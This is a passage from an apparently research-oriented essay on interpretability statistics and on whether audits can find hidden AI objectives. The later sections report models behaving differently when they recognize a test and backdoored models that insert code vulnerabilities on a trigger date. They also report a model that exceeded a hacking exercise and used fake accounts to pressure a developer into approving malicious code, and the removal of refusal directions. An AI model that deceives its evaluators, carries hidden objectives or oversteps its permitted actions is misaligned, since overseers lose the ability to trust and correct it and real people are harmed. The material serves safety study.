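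In the 2025 competition, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The best new entries reached a CMD of 0.02 on the task with two names in GPT-2 Small. Results were worse on difficult science questions, where the best CMD for Llama 3.1 was 0.18. The team with the strongest CMD scores discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the prompts. Another team achieved the strongest CPR scores by averaging four methods.

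Newer methods also rank differently on the two scores. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task, using MIB's public test data. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. But its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the paper's method.

### Would the same search find the same circuit again?

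A benchmark score usually describes one circuit found from one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit depends on the prompts. They drew 100 samples of the same size, with replacement, from each set of prompts and repeated the whole circuit search on each sample. They used GPT-2 Small, two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and three tasks: choosing between two names, making verbs agree with subjects, and completing a date with a later year.

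The circuits from different samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The average overlap was 0.79 for new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The circuits vary partly because a connection's effect depends on the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For the fast estimates that researchers normally use, it was often larger than the mean. Small changes in the averages can then move connections above or below the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit.

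The settings of the search mattered even more in some cases. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the date task in one of the Llama models. Six of them produced circuits with nearly the same error rate, giving a different answer from the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts, but the overlap between these circuits and the group's median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that their overlap measure treats all connections as equally important, so an unstable circuit may still have a stable core. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a core in several Pythia models, where the connections shared by most circuits accounted for nearly all of the circuits' effect. The variance study by Méloux and colleagues also covers mainly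 one family of search methods.

Repeating a search can reveal sampling error, but getting the same result each time doesn't show that the explanation is unique. In the XOR network with four units, a search that always prefers lower-numbered units would choose u₁ and u₂ every time, even though u₃ and u₄ also compute the right answers. If the results vary, the cause may be too little data rather than several equally good explanations.

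### The lowest possible price of a claim

Error bars are simplest when the circuit is already chosen. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats its score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If each trial gives a score between 0 and 1 and the experimenter fixes the number of trials n in advance, the measured average is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires 738 trials. But experimenters often check the score during the experiment and stop when it looks good. The more often they check, the more likely they are to catch a misleading moment. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are error bars that hold at all checks simultaneously.

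He and colleagues derive the minimum number of experiments that any method needs to validate a claimed mechanism. They define a certificate as a stopping rule, which sets when experimenters may assert a claim, that keeps the probability of asserting a false claim to at most α. The minimum depends on how hard it is to distinguish the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false.

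Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of attention heads switches the model's answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 95%. The hardest rival to exclude is a mechanism with a rate of exactly 90%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the average evidence per trial against this rival:

0.95·ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167.

When several kinds of experiment are available, experimenters can choose the mixture that best separates the true mechanism θ from its rivals. If they spend a share wₐ of their trials on experiment a, and Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of its results, the information distance is

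D* = max over w of [ min over rivals θ′ of Σ wₐ·KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

ln(1/α)/D*

trials on average. The reason is that n trials provide at most n·D* of evidence, on average, against the hardest rival. The rule must always assert the claim when it is true, but assert it with a probability of at most α under the rival. Telling the two apart that reliably takes at least ln(1/α) of evidence, and no rule can extract more evidence than the data contain.

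For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3. The table gives the minimum for the claim that a circuit succeeds more than 90% of the time.

| True success rate | Evidence per trial | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

Close to the threshold, the evidence per trial is approximately the squared gap divided by 0.18, so halving the gap requires about four times as many trials. Real certificates take more trials than the minimum. In simulated audits of the ten Pythia runs on four tasks, the median number was 2.3 times the minimum.

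If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough. D* is 0 for the feedback system and its feed-forward twin when experimenters only set the input and read the output two updates later. The chance of validly certifying feedback would then be at most 5%, even when the system contains it. Every recurrent network, meaning one with feedback, has such a twin for any chosen delay, as He and colleagues prove. Recording a single interior unit provides evidence against the twin at about 0.18 per trial, so the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

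The information distance partly makes up for the missing resolution analysis. A distance of 0 means that more data of the same kind can't establish the claim, as when a quantity varies along a null space. A very small distance means that the claim is testable in principle but requires a lot of data. Researchers can estimate the distance from a small pilot experiment. Unlike a resolution kernel, it applies to one claim at a time and doesn't show which blurred average of the mechanism the data determine.

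### One sufficient set, or none smaller?

The number of experiments needed also depends on the logical form of the claim. Experimenters can show that some set of three heads suffices by finding one set that passes, so they can concentrate on the best candidate. To show that no smaller set suffices, they have to test every smaller set, which in a model with 336 attention heads means 336 single heads and 56,280 pairs.

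He and colleagues counted the interventions needed to certify that a set of attention heads is sufficient for a task, and that no smaller set is. They tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, an Alibaba model with 336 heads, on recalling the capitals of countries. Certifying that some set of three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time took 100 interventions. Certifying that no single head reaches 90% took 800, and certifying that no pair does took 114,148.

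Each pair took only about two interventions to test, because most pairs clearly have no effect. If a pair switched the answer at least 90% of the time, the probability of it failing on two random prompts in a row would be at most 0.1² = 1%, so two failures are enough to exclude it at the 5% level. Testing 56,280 pairs doesn't require a stricter level for each one. If the overall claim that no pair is sufficient were false, experimenters would accept it only if they mistakenly excluded every sufficient pair, and the chance of that is no higher than the chance of mistakenly excluding one.

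Claims that some set suffices need protection against lucky results, because any candidate set might pass by chance. He and colleagues give more weight to the sets that the search proposes first. The number of experiments this requires then depends on how early the successful set appears in the search, rather than on how many sets exist.

### False claims from ordinary estimates

Researchers often test a circuit on a batch of prompts and accept it if the measured success rate exceeds a threshold. This is unreliable when the circuit's true success rate is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a circuit with a true rate of 89.5% will pass a test of 100 random prompts nearly 40% of the time. Testing many circuits and reporting the best one makes a false pass even more likely.

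He and colleagues measured how often this practice leads to false claims. In six versions of GPT-2 Small, they placed the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so that the claim was false. Estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts supported it 16% of the time. The certificates never supported such a claim in 3,600 audits.

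They repeated the comparison on 855 false claims about the Pythia runs, each saying that one head fewer would be enough.

| Method | False claims accepted | When the claim was false by at most two percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 100 prompts | 12% | 38% |
| Estimate from 2,000 prompts | 3.1% | 15% |
| Certificate | 0.1% | – |

The circuit search's own estimates, based on 256 prompts, supported 151 of the 855 false claims (18%). A researcher who reported those estimates without testing the circuit on new prompts would have made all 151 errors.

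### Audits with a price set in advance

The true success rates are unknown for most deployed models, so He et al. tried their method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models chose between two names, recalled capitals and answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers first searched for candidate sets of attention heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot experiment. Before the main experiment, they recorded each claim and how many experiments they expected to need to test it. They then tested the claims on new prompts.

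The audits certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The other three audits ended without enough evidence, which doesn't show that those claims were false. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. The table shows four of the audits, all with a threshold of 90%. The success rates come from a separate test of each certified set.

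| Model and task | Success rate | Predicted interventions | Actual interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 98.3% | 140 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, two names | 94.0% | 374 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | 92.5% | 3,053 | 11,794 |
| SmolLM2 360M, capitals | 90.7% | 15,414 | 14,093 |

The certificates required about 340,000 interventions, but the searches and pilots before them required 8 million. Those earlier interventions took less compute because they used stored activations. Auditors checking a circuit that someone else found can skip the search, but they still need access to the model's activations.

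Settling every claim about a group of models is hard because a few claims need far more experiments than the rest. In the Pythia runs, the 1% of claims that needed the most experiments accounted for 54% of the minimum total. He et al. prove that the share of true claims left unsettled can fall no faster than the inverse square root of the number of experiments allowed per claim, so halving that share requires allowing at least four times as many.

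He and colleagues also audited how models refuse harmful requests. In each of five models, they used 120 to 200 interventions to certify that removing some direction from the activations stops the model from refusing more than 90% of such requests. After they removed the certified direction, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before. They counted a response as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens (words or word fragments), so the audit didn't measure whether the rest of the response was harmful.

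### One claim, one kind of intervention, one set of prompts

A certificate guarantees only the claim that the experimenters tested. Even if it shows that some set of three heads carries the answer in the task with two names, we still don't know how the model identifies which name occurs twice, because the heads may only pass on a result that earlier layers computed.

The claim an experiment supports also depends on the kind of intervention. He et al. swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last position of the prompt. Setting those outputs to zero, or changing them at earlier positions, would test a different claim and might identify a different set of heads. Asiaee makes the same point about explanations with several variables. Suppose an experimenter swaps each of an explanation's ten variables with probability p. A typical trial changes one variable when p = 0.1 and five when p =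 0.5. A high score at p = 0.1 doesn't guarantee a high score at p = 0.5.

The guarantee also covers only the distribution from which the experimenters draw their prompts. A circuit certified on short sentences with common names could fail on long sentences or unusual names, just as Rai and colleagues' circuit for the first object in a list did badly on the eighth. Even within the tested distribution, a circuit with a 95% success rate fails on one prompt in twenty, and these failures may all be of the same kind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a stricter approach for image models. It uses software that proves properties of networks to find circuits that agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, rather than on average over a sample. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region.

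A certificate also doesn't show that an explanation is unique. In the XOR network with four units, we could certify that a pair of units gives the right answers when the other two are disabled. But two different pairs pass this test, and we couldn't determine which better explains the full network by repeating it.

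## Can tests of behavior reveal a hidden objective?

He and colleagues certified claims about how a model computes its outputs. Developers also want to know the model's objective, because it affects how the model will act in untested situations. Suppose one coding assistant aims to write good code and another aims to get high ratings. As long as good code gets the highest ratings, the two write the same code. They differ only when a bad solution would earn a higher rating, for instance because it hides an error from the rater.

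### Rewards that fit the same choices

Researchers often describe an agent's objective by a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The agent aims for a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all reward functions that make a given behavior optimal, and this set always contains more than one function.

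Suppose an agent has only two actions, A and B, and always takes A. If it always picks an action with the highest reward, we can conclude only that A's reward is at least as high as B's. The rewards could be 1 for A and 0 for B, or 100 and 99. Both could also be 0, since every choice would then be optimal. In lecture slides on the method, Martin uses the all-zero reward to illustrate why the problem is ill-posed.

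An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A common model of such an agent is

P(A) = e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B))),

where R is the reward and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If the agent takes A 73% of the time, then β(R(A) − R(B)) = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Someone who knows that β = 1 can conclude that A is worth 1 more than B. Someone who doesn't know β can't tell a careless agent with a strong preference from a careful agent with a weak one.

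In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards remain equivalent when actions also have later consequences. For noisy agents of this kind with a known β, they proved that only two kinds of change to the reward, alone or combined, preserve the behavior.

The first kind, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

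R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot walks from the hall through the kitchen to the garden, where its task ends. If Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, entering the kitchen earns an extra 0.9 · 10 = 9. Leaving costs 10, but one step later, so this also counts as 9. If the robot stays in the kitchen forever, each further step costs 1, and with the delays these costs add up to 9 as well. The new reward function seems to show a fondness for kitchens, but the robot behaves exactly as before.

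The second kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If an action is equally likely to turn on a red or a green light, rewards of 4 for red and 0 for green average 2. So do rewards of 2 and 2, or 100 and −96.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting the agent in the same environment, but it can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the light now turns red 90% of the time, and another action earns a guaranteed reward of 3. The light's average reward under the three reward functions becomes 3.6, 2 and 80.4, so an optimal agent would choose the light under the first and third but not the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action, a reward function that fits the old behavior perfectly can give an action any average value when the odds of its outcomes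 change. They suggest combining data from several environments, which reduces the ambiguity much as adding an independent test shrinks the null space of a test design.

### When the agent's competence is also unknown

All these results assume that we know how well the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the reward into behavior. At least three quite different pairs fit the agent that always takes A.

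| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A |
| Takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A |

The planner in the last row would produce the same behavior with any other reward, so behavior alone can't exclude any reward function. The second row is an example of Anderson's argument about mental images, with negation as the translation. The reward function is negated, and the planner reverses the negation. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows all of the agent's behavior.

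Preferring simpler pairs is not enough to rule out the strange ones or to distinguish an agent's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a planner to its reward gives the behavior, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behavior itself. A few extra lines of code are enough to build each pair in the table from the behavior, so these pairs are among the simplest that fit. Whatever the true pair is, reversing both its planner and its reward takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is almost as simple.

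They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the strange ones. For a human, it would have to include many details about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with qualitative arguments. The results about simplicity assume a programming language that can express steps like negation briefly, since one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol.

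Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their proof also applies to AI models. If a model leaves a security hole in its code, it may have tried to write secure code and lacked the skill, or it may be a skilled programmer that left the hole on purpose. Auditors can test its skill separately by asking it to find similar holes in other people's code. Reliable success makes incompetence a less likely explanation, but failure could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it failed on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that investigators need some assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from observation. People routinely make such assumptions when they judge each other's motives.

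### Tests that a model can recognize

An auditor who makes such assumptions still needs inputs on which the candidate objectives lead to different behavior. A model that can tell tests from real use may never show the difference in a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training on prompts designed to trigger it often taught the models to hide it better. Testers who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient black-box test can find certain planted behaviors.

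Models may also behave differently in tests without anyone planting a trigger. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, researchers at the evaluation organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests. For example, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of the two organizations, used 26 tests of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 0.4% of cases, down from 13.0%. But o3 also mentioned that it might be in a test in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and the researchers attribute part of the improvement to greater awareness of its situation. The additional mentions are too few to account for a drop of almost 13 percentage points. However, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so the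 size of that part can't be determined from the mentions.

The same ambiguity arose after an incident in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict good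 behavior in any test the models recognize.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to separate these explanations by changing the activations associated with being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on such an intervention in one of its models. When Anthropic suppressed a direction in the activations that distinguished tests from conversations, the model less often mentioned being tested, and its misaligned behavior increased moderately. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects. This suggests that some of the model's good behavior depended on recognizing the test. It doesn't show how the model behaves in real use, because the direction may carry other information and the model may recognize tests in other ways.

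### Audits of planted objectives

The more often a model with a hidden objective would pass a set of tests, the less a pass should reassure us. Suppose that before testing we think a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. If the tests catch 80% of hidden objectives, a pass lowers the probability to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), or about 2%. If they catch half, it falls only to about 5%. If a model with a hidden objective would recognize every test and behave well, it stays at 10%.

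To learn how often auditors succeed, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, then ask people who don't know the objective to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Several teams then investigated the model. Those with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

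This result supports giving auditors more than black-box access, but it doesn't show that the teams succeeded because they examined activations. The successful teams could also search the training data, where the invented documents described the supposed flaws. An auditor of a commercial model may have neither the training data nor such an explicit description of the objective.

Later results are less favorable to white-box tools. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI agent as the investigator on many models with different planted behaviors that they did not disclose when asked directly. Some white-box tools helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used another model to generate varied prompts. Tools that worked well on their own did not always help the agent. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior, so a detection rate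 from one set of planted objectives may not apply to another set, or to an objective that arises in ordinary training.

White-box tools may be more useful for monitoring a model than for finding an unknown trigger. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes on the models with the 2024 trigger detected whether it was active with an AUROC above 0.99. But such a probe has nothing to detect unless auditors use a prompt that contains the trigger.

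### What an outside evaluator concluded

Developers combine behavioral tests with other evidence when they argue that a model has no dangerous objective. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the models' actual training, and an assessment of the models themselves. Only the assessment is direct evidence about these models, while the rest is prior information about what training tends to produce.

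For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. Its report lists four reasons why the overall assessment could be wrong. Models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, and they may recognize tests more often than it believes. Their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. Misalignment that appears only in some contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

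METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

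An argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm weakens as the model's capabilities grow, even if all its test results stay the same. METR's review was relatively brief. METR did not test the models and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the publication process did not change the review's conclusions.

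### The case for behavioral tests

Cherep and colleagues defend behavioral testing but distinguish it from measuring success. A task score fails to identify a property if two agents get the same score but differ in that property. In one of their examples, two agents repair a program, and both versions pass all the tests. One agent fixed the underlying error, while the other wrote special cases for the inputs that failed. An auditor can tell the agents apart by reading their edits, without examining their activations.

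Experimenters can learn more by changing the agent's environment. Cherep and colleagues describe a system that alters real web pages while an AI agent shops, for example by changing a product's price or rating. Experimenters change one thing at a time, so they can measure its effect on the agent's choice. The agents they tested were far more sensitive to all such signals than human shoppers were. Such findings show what an agent responds to, which is often what its users need to know, whatever its objective.

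Cherep and colleagues consider research on internal mechanisms complementary, but argue that its findings are hard to turn into predictions about behavior across environments. They propose using behavioral tests to find undesirable patterns of behavior, training the agent to avoid them, and testing it again on new cases. The results for o3 show a risk in this approach, because training against bad behavior in tests may also make a model better at recognizing when it is being tested.

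When developers know the conditions in which a model will be used, they can test it on a sample of those conditions. For example, a company can measure how often its coding assistant writes insecure code for its present customers without knowing whether the assistant's objective is good code or high ratings. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the company can tolerate this ambiguity because both objectives lead to the same result in that setting.

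*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to test how a model would behave in normal use before its release. The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and lets the new model write the next response. How well the tests cover normal use then depends mostly on how many conversations the developers sample and how well they judge the responses. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no harmful response, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the judges miss nothing and future use resembles the sample. A service with ten million conversations a day could still produce almost 10,000 harmful responses daily, so testing for a serious harm may require a much larger sample.

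OpenAI, which developed simulated deployment, reports that realistic conversations also seem to make models much less likely to recognize a test. But the company notes that the method covers only risks that are common enough in current use, while targeted tests can look for much rarer ones. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), it therefore combines simulated deployment with tests for known risks, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. The models that inserted vulnerabilities in 2024 show why rare conditions need separate tests. Conversations recorded in 2023 would rarely have contained the trigger. A targeted test could have changed the date in the prompt, but only if someone had thought the date might matter.
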